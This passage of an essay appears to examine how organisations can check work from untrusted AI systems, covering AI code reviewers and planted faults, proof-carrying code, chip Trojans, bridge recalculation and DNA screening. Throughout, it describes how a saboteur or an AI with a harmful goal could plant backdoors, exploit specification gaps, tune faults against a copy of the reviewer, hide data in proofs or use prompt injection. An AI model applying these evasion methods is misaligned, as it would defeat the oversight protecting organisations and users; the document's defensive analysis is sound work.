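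In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a change to the download tool curl could make the program use memory it had already released. Four models reported that it failed to release the memory, and three reported a logic error in the line. Such a report at least sends a person to the right file, but they may disprove the explanation and move on without finding the flaw.

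The models found nearly three quarters of the memory errors on average but only about half of the logic errors. This is a problem for catching planted faults, since a secret password is a logic error. Special security software around the model didn't reliably help. OpenAI's software lowered the detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost.

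In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that three AI reviewers caught 85–91% of 1,088 planted faults but did worse on long change histories. A second vendor's reviewer caught about two thirds of the faults a Claude reviewer had missed. The 85–91% rates are higher than those for accidental vulnerabilities, but the two benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so planted faults aren't necessarily easier to find. A saboteur who could test a fault on the organisation's own reviewer would probably succeed more often.

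### AI reviewers in everyday use

Developers act on AI reviewers' suggestions much less often than on human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those from AI agents. But the agents made far more suggestions, 88,011 compared with 25,673. These figures imply that developers adopted roughly 14,500 suggestions from each group and did not adopt about 73,000 of the agents' suggestions.

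A suggestion that developers don't adopt isn't always wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of the rejected AI suggestions and found that 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24.0%, the developer fixed the code differently, so the agent had probably pointed to a real problem. The data predate the current models.

The content of reviewers' comments may matter more for catching planted faults. Over 95% of the agents' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. A question like that can expose a planted fault even if the reviewer doesn't suspect one, because the author has to invent a reason.

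*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared the outcomes of pull requests after different kinds of review. Maintainers merged 45.2% of those that only AI agents had commented on and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. The study also examined 98 abandoned pull requests from the agent-only group and, judging partly by keywords, found that 60.2% had mostly unhelpful comments.

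Chowdhury and colleagues' data don't really support their conclusion that agents shouldn't replace human reviewers. People may not bother to comment on changes they don't want, and a low merge rate could also mean that a reviewer was good at finding problems. The researchers didn't check the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as unhelpful. None of the agents had formally approved or rejected anything, so the study can't show what happens when agents make that decision.

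### The false-alarm problem

When planted faults are rare, nearly all of an AI reviewer's alarms about them will be false, as with a human reviewer. Suppose again that one change in 10,000 contains a planted fault, and that the AI reviewer flags 90% of planted faults, instead of half, and 1% of harmless changes. The share of alarms that are true is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of changes with a planted fault, d is the detection rate and f is the share of harmless changes that the reviewer flags. With p = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the result is about 0.9%, or more than 100 false alarms for each true one.

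Even if the reviewer flagged every planted fault, still only 1% of its alarms would be true. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless changes would help much more, raising that share to about 8%.

People still have to sort the alarms, about 100 for every 10,000 changes. At half an hour each, that takes 50 hours, which is manageable for a company that merges 10,000 changes a month. Keeping the sorters alert is harder, because 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If they recognise only half of the real faults flagged, the combined detection rate falls from 90% to 45%.

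A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI models frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements. At a rate of 10%, sorting the alarms would take 500 hours. But many alarms that are false in this sense will point to accidental bugs, which are worth fixing anyway.

A second AI reviewer can reduce either false alarms or misses, but not both. If both reviewers have the rates above, acting only when both raise an alarm leaves about one false alarm per 10,000 changes but lowers detection to 81%. Acting when either raises an alarm increases detection to 99% but produces about 200 false alarms. These figures assume that the reviewers make independent errors. In practice, strange but harmless code is likely to set off both, and a well-disguised fault may get past both.

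An organisation can avoid some of the work of sorting true alarms from false ones by having a different person or AI system rewrite every flagged change from the original request. Even if the alarm was true, the new version is unlikely to contain the same planted fault. This takes more computing but less human attention. The organisation should still keep the flagged version, because otherwise nobody will find out that there was a saboteur.

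### When the reviewer depends on the author

A second reviewer helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the author's. If both use the same model, the reviewer will tend to overlook what the author overlooked, because they had the same training. A model that learned to write a flaw from poisoned training data may also have learned to accept that flaw in review. If the model acquired a harmful goal, both the author and the reviewer have it.

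Agents that review agent-written code often seem to be reviewing their own work. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations with this kind of review, and in 94% of them the agent had written the code itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated a code change as more correct and less risky when it appeared to be their own. They also approved insecure changes more often, especially when the change came from an earlier turn of the same conversation.

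Starting a new session hides the author's reasoning from the reviewer. An early paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported that this improved reviews, but its author later found a much smaller effect. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) excluded some data of uncertain origin and reported scores of 28.6% for reviews in a new session and 27.1% for reviews in the same session, which is not a significant difference. The score combines missed errors and false alarms.

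Song also tested reviewers from other vendors, on 30 programs and documents into which he had inserted 150 errors. Two reviews by the author's model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing vendors.

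Another experiment suggests that a reviewing model's ability matters at least as much as its vendor. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a final version.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
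|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's solutions and broke 13 that had worked. A reviewer that can edit code can therefore add faults, so somebody has to check its edits too.

Models from different vendors also share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some overlap in errors even among answers that OpenAI and Anthropic models gave with high confidence, but it compared only 46 questions.

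In the benchmark of 265 accidental vulnerabilities, all eight models missed the same 23. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight, calculated from their individual miss rates, would have been 0.05. Some vulnerabilities are evidently hard for all of the models, much as the unchecked number was hard for most human readers.

A reviewer from another vendor can still be influenced by the author through the text it reads. Comments, names and the description of the change can suggest that a suspicious passage is harmless, or contain a prompt injection. Stripping out comments and descriptions removes most of this influence, but names and quoted text remain, and the reviewer can then no longer notice when the code doesn't match its description. One solution is to have it judge the bare code first and then compare its findings with the author's account.

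Fixed rules give a code author less control over what the reviewer looks for. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a system at GA technologies that starts several AI reviewers without the coding agent's conversation history. One reads rule files that the company keeps with its code, but it chooses which rules are relevant, and the system runs on the author's own machine. This is fine for helping an honest developer, but to guard against a saboteur, the company would have to run the reviewer on a machine the author can't access and have it apply every rule.

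| Measure | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The author's reasoning and earlier conversation | The model's blind spots and any harmful goal |
| Different vendor | Some blind spots and probably a shared goal | Errors common to most models |
| No comments or description | Most persuasion and hidden instructions | Names, quoted text and the code itself |
| Fixed rules | The author's influence on what to check | Faults that no rule covers |

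### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents should replace people as the normal reviewers of code. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing style and sharing knowledge, at lower cost. He thinks having people review AI-written code is a dead end, because they can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks right. He puts the time spent on human review at 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and argues that for routine changes this now outweighs the benefit.

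He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, so he doesn't go as far as StrongDM, which forbids human review altogether.

Much of this is convincing for accidental faults. People do approve changes without really reading them, and the best models find most real vulnerabilities in minutes. But Monperrus offers no new data and relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can fix reported problems, not whether they can find unnoticed ones. OpenAI has also said that SWE-bench Verified, the source of some of his figures, is no longer a good measure of coding ability.

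Monperrus's second claim is that human review was useful as an independent check on human authors, and that this assumption no longer holds when an agent writes the code. But a person is surely more independent of an AI author than another AI system is. He does show that people are slow and miss a lot, which is a reason to give them less to read.

He recognises that the author and reviewer may miss the same problems, and proposes either requiring several agents to agree or using models that specialise in security. Requiring agreement helps when one agent notices what the others miss, but it would not have caught the 23 vulnerabilities that all eight models missed. The two security products tested on the same benchmark had opposite effects. He also concedes that prompt injection has no complete solution.

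A separate objection is that customers and courts will want a person to answer for any harmful change that gets through, and an AI system can't do that. Monperrus replies that named people would still approve regulated and high-risk code. For the rest, an organisation could hold somebody responsible for choosing the reviewers and measuring how well they work. This seems at least as honest as having an engineer approve hundreds of changes he hasn't read.

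The weak point is the choice of which changes a person reviews. Monperrus would involve people when an agent is uncertain or when a change crosses a set risk threshold. An agent fooled by a planted fault won't be uncertain, so only the threshold protects against such faults. It should depend on what the changed code can access, not on the agent's assessment of the code. Changes to the AI reviewers' own instructions and settings should also require human approval, since an insider who could change those without approval could get anything else through.

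## Replacing line-by-line review with machine-checked proofs

Tests run a program on some of its possible inputs, and human or AI reviewers form an opinion of the code. A saboteur can look for a fault that gets past both. A machine-checked proof covers every input and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it covers only properties that somebody has stated precisely.

### Answers that are easy to check

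Some problems are hard to solve even though anyone can check a solution. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core, and any laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second. The check works equally well whoever supplied the answer, so even someone who completely distrusts an AI system can let it factor numbers.

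An organisation needs to choose the condition for accepting an answer carefully. Suppose it asks an AI system to sort a list, and accepts any list in which each number is at least as large as the one before. A computer can make the 999,999 comparisons needed for a million numbers almost instantly, but an empty list or a list of zeros would also pass. The organisation must also require that the result contain the same numbers as the original, each the same number of times.

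A program could sort every list correctly and also send a copy to a stranger, so checking its results one by one doesn't show that it is safe. A proof about the program itself can rule this out for every possible input. The usual technique for loops is to find an invariant, a statement that is true each time the program starts another pass. In a program that adds up a list, one invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. This is true at the start, when the program has read nothing and the total is zero. Each pass adds the next item, which keeps it true. So when the program reaches the end, the total is the sum of the whole list, however long it is.

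Finding the right invariants can take a lot of ingenuity, and no algorithm can find a proof for every correct program. But checking a finished proof is mechanical, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

### Proof-carrying code, step by step

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), described how a computer can use this asymmetry to run programs safely from a source it has no reason to trust. The method works as follows:

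1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations that a program may perform and the conditions for each, for example that the program may read a memory location only if it holds data meant for that program. The policy also fixes what the program can rely on when it starts and what has to be true when it finishes.
2. The producer writes the program and adds an invariant for each loop. A fixed procedure turns the program, the invariants and the policy into one logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
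3. The recipient computes the verification condition again from the code that arrived. A small checker then tests whether the proof really proves that formula, and the recipient rejects the program if it doesn't.
4. The recipient runs the program as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

Because the recipient computes the formula itself, the producer can't attach a valid proof that belongs to a different program. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. A digital signature would only show who sent the program, and Necula points out that even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

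Necula and Lee (1996) had already applied the idea to operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. One use was packet filters, small programs that decide which network data an application receives. Their filters ran ten times faster than equivalent filters written for a standard system that checks each operation as it happens.

The guarantee was narrow. In another of Necula's examples, a hand-written function adds up a list. His policy guarantees that the function reads only valid memory locations and returns a whole number if it finishes. It doesn't guarantee that the number is the sum, so a function that always returned zero would pass.

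Proof-carrying code seems well suited to untrusted AI systems, since the producer does nearly all the work and it doesn't matter who or what introduced the harm. A saboteur with a copy of a scanner can try different versions of a fault until one passes. A copy of a proof checker doesn't give him this advantage, because if the checker and the policy are sound, any version that passes must obey the policy.

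The proof can itself contain a large hidden channel, because proofs are often much longer than the programs they are about. An organisation worried about leaks could check the proof inside the isolated system's boundary, on a machine the AI system can't influence, and release only the code.

### What the recipient still has to trust

The trusted base includes the checker, the procedure that computes the verification condition, the axioms of the logic and the hardware model, which describes what each processor instruction does. The checker is probably the least worrying of these. Necula reports that a simple version of its rules takes only a couple of pages of code, so several people can study it closely.

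A mistake in the axioms can make the whole check worthless. For ordinary whole numbers, x + 1 is always greater than x. On many computers, a 32-bit number wraps round to the lowest value after it reaches the highest, so the rule has an exception. If the axioms include both the rule and the wrapping, they contradict each other, and a producer can prove anything from a contradiction, including that a backdoor is safe. Necula admitted that he had chosen his axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding new ones as he needed them. A human programmer might never notice such a contradiction, but an AI system that tries millions of proofs could well find it, even without bad intent, because the contradiction makes every proof easy.

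Hardware doesn't always match the model either. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory locations so rapidly that the contents of neighbouring ones change. It can do this while reading only memory it is allowed to read.

Modern proof tools also have weak points. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, allows a file to add new axioms. It also accepts a placeholder for a missing proof and gives only a warning. A file can also run its own code while Lean checks it. Someone who receives a Lean proof from an untrusted source should therefore run it in isolation, list the axioms it depends on and check the finished proof again with a separate program.

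### A login routine that meets its specification

People still have to read the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. Suppose the accounting service wants a proof for its login routine, and an engineer specifies that the routine must let a user in if the password is correct. For a user u and a password p, this is

correct(u, p) → accept(u, p)

An AI system delivers a routine that accepts a password if it is correct or if it equals one secret thirty-character string. The routine meets its specification because the engineer required it to accept every correct password but forgot to require it to reject incorrect ones. The checker therefore correctly accepts the proof.

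The remedy is to require that the routine lets a user in if and only if the password is correct:

correct(u, p) ↔ accept(u, p)

Machine-checked proofs improve on testing and human review here. The backdoor makes the routine accept a string that isn't the user's password, so the proof fails however well the author disguises the code.

But the routine could still write every password to a log file, the flaw that nearly all the uninstructed reviewers missed in the 2022 experiment. The engineer can rule that out by adding to the specification that the routine may change nothing except a count of failed attempts. The routine might still leak passwords through the time it takes to respond, which is one of Lampson's covert channels. Or a different part of the program could replace the stored password with an attacker's, and the login routine would let the attacker in while still meeting its specification.

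Each gap in a specification is easy to close once somebody has thought of it, but a saboteur who can read the specification will exploit whatever it leaves out. One defence is to have another AI system try first to write harmful programs that meet the specification, since every success reveals a gap. Mathematicians who collect formal statements of open problems find some of their mistakes in a similar way, when an AI system proves or disproves a statement they had worded wrongly.

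*AxDafny* (2026) tested an AI system that writes programs with proofs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty, the system produced a verified solution for 52. The researchers then translated these solutions into Python and ran the contest's own tests. Six passed, 44 exceeded the time limit and two ran out of memory. The verifier had checked that the programs would give correct answers, but not that they would run fast enough. The translation into Python may explain some of the slowness.

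### What proofs cost

seL4 is the classic example of a large verified program. It is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls access to memory and hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The team verified 7,500 lines of the C code with 200,000 lines of proof, about 27 for each line of code. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years, of which about twelve went into verifying the kernel itself.

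Verifying seL4's 7,500 lines of C took 25 person-years, or about 300 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying the Bun rewrite, which has more than half a million lines, would take about 1,800 person-years. People also still had to read the specification of what seL4 should do, which was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code.

The kernel proof in *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) later extended the proofs to the compiled program, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted, and to access control and information flow. The proofs now run to 1.3 million lines. The seL4 project's own *Fact Sheet* claims that nobody has found a violation of a verified property since 2009. That claim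 doesn't cover faults outside the verified properties, which is one reason the developers still test the kernel.

Some outside evidence also suggests that proofs prevent faults. The seL4 project quotes researchers who tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, had none of a kind of bug that they found in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its latest version was the only compiler in which they couldn't find an error that produced wrong code. They were looking for accidental bugs, but a proof that covers every input should work just as well against planted faults of the same kind.

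AI systems have greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model gets a finished Dafny program and has to restore the missing hints that the verifier needs. In the newer vericoding benchmark, the model gets only a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| DafnyBench, original study | about 68% for the best model |
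| DafnyBench, repeated in 2025 | about 89% for the best model, 96% for all models together |
| Vericoding, in Dafny | 82% |
| Vericoding, in Rust with the Verus verifier | 44% |
| Vericoding, in Lean | 27% |

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe progress on DafnyBench as a rise from 68% to 96%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% figure counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it, so 89% is the fairer comparison. An organisation with access to several models may still find the 96% figure more useful, because it can run all of them and keep whichever proof passes. A wrong proof wastes only computing time.

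These results are about a year old, and progress in mathematics since then suggests that today's models would do much better. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The translation took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a start-up, had meanwhile formalised a famous classification theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so.

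Success in mathematics doesn't carry over completely to software, because mathematicians have usually agreed on what a theorem says before anyone formalises the proof. The benchmarks supply a formal specification, but most programs don't have one. If an AI system also writes the specification, the organisation has to review it as untrusted output, though it will often be much shorter than the code and proof together.

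### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has formalised many of the proofs in Lean and will add more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalised. Quanta Magazine gives a figure of about a third, perhaps because it counted differently or earlier.

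OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal proof could contain errors. On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, partly to repair proofs and correct statements. Human readers often overlook a wrong sign, but a proof checker would reject any step that it makes invalid.

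Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, but a specialist might need weeks to be sure of one that has no Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems.

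With a formal proof, a reader who trusts Lean needs to read only the theorem's formal statement and the definitions it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier 249-page OpenAI release of ten results, all with Lean proofs. Readers could skip most of the pages if they only wanted to know whether the results were true, but not if they wanted to understand the results or know whether they were new or important.

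The reader also has to check that the computer-checked proof matches the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof does describe a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably sound, but readers of the paper were studying an argument that no computer had checked. The same mistake in software would be to verify one version of a program and release another.

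### Proving narrower properties

Some of the most important properties may never have a usable specification. One is that a program does nothing its user would object to. People can't list all their objections in advance, and many depend on facts outside the program, such as whether a bank account belongs to a supplier or a thief. It is no easier to specify that a program contains no planted faults, because whether a fault was planted depends on the author's intentions.

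People who favour proofs reply that an organisation can prove narrower properties that many kinds of harm would have to violate. It could require that a component never contacts the network, reads only the current customer's records and changes only its own files. Necula's safety policy and seL4's proofs about access and information flow are examples of this approach. One short policy can cover thousands of programs, so experts can spend weeks looking for gaps in it, which they couldn't do if every change needed a new specification.

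Narrow proofs also help reviewers who rank changes by what the code can access. If a proof shows that a date-formatting function can't reach passwords or the network, the function can do little worse than show wrong dates, so reviewing it isn't urgent.

When an AI system rewrites an existing program, the old version can serve as the specification. The organisation requires a proof that both versions behave identically, much as chip designers routinely compare two versions of a circuit. In principle, this would suit a project like the Bun rewrite. It would catch a secret password added to the new version, but it would also preserve every fault in the old program.

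The strongest objection is that some programs need dangerous powers to work. A payroll program has to be able to send money, so a rule about access can't stop it from paying the wrong person. Preventing that requires a specification of who should receive how much, including tax, overtime and sick pay, which may be nearly as long as the program. An organisation can still reduce the problem by moving the few lines that release payments into a separate component and proving that nothing else can send money. Reviewers then have to read those lines, and the rules for calculating the amounts, very carefully.

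## Checking designs for chips, structures and biological molecules

A design for a chip, a bridge or a protein can't do harm until somebody makes the object, whereas a program can do harm as soon as somebody runs it. The organisation therefore has one more chance to stop a harmful design. Fabrication is often so slow and expensive that a careful check beforehand adds little to the total time and cost.

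Faults that get past the checks are harder to fix in physical products than in software. In 1994 the public learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers wrongly because a table built into the chip was missing entries. Intel couldn't repair the chips in people's computers with an update, as a software company would have done, and had to offer replacements, at a cost of $475 million.

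Tests on the finished object are also slow, and some destroy it. A laboratory may need weeks to make and test one protein, and measuring the full strength of a new bridge would mean loading it until it collapsed. Reading the design can't replace these tests if the reader can't see the harm in it. A chip layout consists of millions of small shapes, and a protein's sequence is a string of letters from which the reader can't tell what the molecule will do in the body.

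### From a description to silicon

Engineers start designing a digital chip by describing its behaviour in a language that looks like a programming language. For example, an engineer might write a line that makes the chip add two stored numbers on each tick of its clock. Software turns the description into a circuit of logic cells, which are small standard parts that each carry out an operation such as AND or NOT. Other software then places the cells and routes the wires between them. The result is the layout, a file containing the exact shapes that the factory prints onto silicon for each layer of the chip.

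| Stage | What engineers compare | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Simulated behaviour with intended behaviour | Faults that only untried inputs reveal |
| Circuit | Its logic with that of the description | Faults already in the description |
| Layout | The circuit that its shapes form with the intended circuit | Faults already in the circuit |
| Finished chip | Microscope images with the layout | Faults already in the layout, and changes that the images don't show |

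A simulation runs the chip's description on a computer before the chip exists. Like other tests, it covers only the inputs somebody tries. Intel estimated that the Pentium got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong.

Equivalence checking covers every input. Suppose f(x) is the output that the description requires for an input x, and g(x) is the output of the circuit. The checker looks for an x for which

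f(x) ≠ g(x)

The expressions NOT (a AND b) and (NOT a) OR (NOT b) look different but give the same output for all four combinations of a and b. A circuit with 64 inputs has far too many combinations to try, so an equivalence checker uses the rules of logic either to prove that two versions of the circuit always agree or to find an input for which they differ. To keep the problem manageable, it splits both versions at their registers, the cells that store values between clock ticks, and compares the logic in between. Some circuits, especially large multipliers, can still be too hard to check this way.

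Suppose somebody tampers with the software that produces the circuit from its description, so that it adds a few cells that switch off memory protection when one particular 64-bit number arrives. A simulation would almost certainly never try that number. An equivalence checker would detect the change because the circuit no longer behaves as the description says it should. But if the author of the description put the trigger in the description itself, the circuit contains it too, and the checker correctly reports a match. The description serves as the specification, and it can have the same gaps as the specification for a proof.

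AI systems already work at several of these stages. In 2021 Google described a system that arranges the large blocks of a chip, and said it had used the resulting layouts in its own AI processors. Outside researchers dispute how much better the system is than older methods. In 2023 researchers at New York University had ChatGPT write the description of a small processor, then sent the design to a factory. In 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that the new version had to pass verification before it could go into a future processor.

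Some of these jobs are much safer than others to give to an untrusted AI system. If an organisation already has a description of the chip that it trusts, it can let the system work out the circuit and the layout, because other tools can check even strange-looking results against the description. If the system writes the description, those later checks won't reveal a fault planted in it, so somebody has to review the description like any other code.

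Equivalence checking also covers only the logic. Two layouts with the same function can differ in how soon they wear out or in how much their power consumption reveals about a secret key. Engineers have to check those properties separately.

### Hardware Trojans and the microscope

A hardware Trojan is a malicious modification of a chip that might shut it down on command or leak secret data. Many companies that design chips have no factory, so they send the layout to another company's factory, where an employee could alter it shortly before production.

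*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study presented in 2023 by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested whether microscope images would reveal such changes. The team had four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology, known by sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and their original layouts. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. He made ten changes per chip at random positions. Each made it look as if the factory had added a logic cell or replaced one with another type. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

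The researchers milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the layer of cells, which they photographed with an electron microscope. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images. Software aligned the pictures with the layout and cropped out an image of each cell. Where the layout had only filler, the software checked for the small connections that a working cell has. Elsewhere, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type that should be there.

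| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive. The check also raised 517 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 was real, but false alarms are less of a problem here than they are for code. A reviewer can probably settle many of them by looking at the picture again, and a cleaner laboratory would prevent some, since dust or debris affected 161 cells.

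All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the software found only three of the six replacements. A saboteur would therefore do better to replace cells than to add them. But a useful Trojan probably needs several cells, which makes it easier to detect. If it consists of five replaced cells, and the software has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%. The 50% rate comes from only six cells, however, and the missed ones may have had something in common.

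Some Trojans might not appear in such pictures. The team examined only the layer of cells, so a change confined to the wiring above it could go unnoticed. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described a Trojan that alters the chemical treatment of the silicon but leaves every shape the same. Other researchers later showed that a microscope can reveal this change too, with more work.

The examination destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample and has to infer that the rest are the same. That inference is fairly safe when the chips leave the factory, because a whole batch is normally printed with one set of masks, the stencils made from the layout. Putting a Trojan in only some of the chips would take a second set, and masks are expensive. The inference is weaker by the time the chips reach the buyer, because somebody could swap a few on the way.

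The team took about 36 hours to examine slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, examining a 500-square-millimetre processor with one microscope would take more than two years. Microscopes designed specifically for chips may be faster. But factories have made 28-nanometre chips since about 2011, and the newest processors have much smaller parts, which are probably harder to check.

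Imaging compares a chip with its layout, so it can reveal tampering during manufacture or transport but not faults that an AI put in the design. Puschner and colleagues distrusted the factory and the transport, and assumed that the design was free of Trojans. The faulty Pentiums would have passed this check, because the table entries were missing from the design itself.

### A second calculation for bridges

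An independent engineer can check a bridge design by calculating from scratch whether the bridge will stand. Comparing the drawing with an earlier version doesn't prove that it's safe.

The UK's rules for bridges and other highway structures sort designs into categories, mainly by how complex the structure is and how serious a failure would be. A colleague of the designer can check a simple design, but a separate organisation must check those in Category 3, the most demanding. Its engineers work from the drawings and the agreed assumptions, such as traffic loads, without the original calculations. They build their own model of the structure and compare its results with the designer's. The system dates from the early 1970s, after several box-girder bridges had collapsed during construction, including one at Milford Haven in Wales, where four people died.

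A second calculation can find errors that nobody would see in a drawing. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord during a test. The designers' computer model had underestimated the forces in part of the structure by 47%, so they had made some walls too weak. After the accident, engineers did a more careful calculation, which predicted that the base would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it had failed.

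Independent recalculation should work about as well against planted faults as against accidental ones. A beam that is too thin will fail the check whether or not somebody made it thin on purpose, and the checkers don't read the designer's argument that it is strong enough. A saboteur would do better to attack the assumptions that the design and the check share. If an AI system supplies a false figure for soil strength, the second calculation will repeat the error, so the checkers should take such figures from the original survey.

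Designers and checkers can also both miss an effect that engineers don't yet know to look for. London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways when crowds walked across it on its opening day in 2000. The design standards of the time didn't cover this effect of footsteps, so a second team following them could easily have missed it too.

An underfunded design review may leave out the important part. In 2018 a footbridge in Miami collapsed during construction, killing six people. An outside firm had reviewed the design for about $61,000, less than 1% of the bridge's cost. The firm had checked the design only for the finished bridge, not for the stages of construction, and one of its engineers told investigators that the budget and schedule hadn't allowed for more.

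AI could put more pressure on budgets for checking designs. Suppose engineers need 1,000 hours to design a bridge, and another firm needs 300 hours to check it. If an AI system cuts the design work to 50 hours, the check rises from 23% of the engineering time to 86%, and will look like the obvious place to save money. But the bridge would still cost as much to build, and a collapse would do as much damage. Even if the AI system produces a thousand versions, only the one the owner builds needs the full check. Selection reduces the checking less for AI-written code, because organisations run most of the code they accept.

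A second AI system could do the recalculation for much less money, but it might share the first one's errors, as AI reviewers of code do. Two human teams could also share errors if they use the same analysis software. Rough calculations by hand are also useful because they take little time and don't depend on either the AI system or the software.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biological designs become physical when a laboratory sends a DNA sequence to a supplier as text and receives the synthesised molecule. Ram (2026) calls these suppliers "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists" in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*. Some laboratories can also make DNA themselves with benchtop synthesisers.

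DNA suppliers usually compare each order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other biological risks, as Gammack explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers, including Gammack's company, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol.

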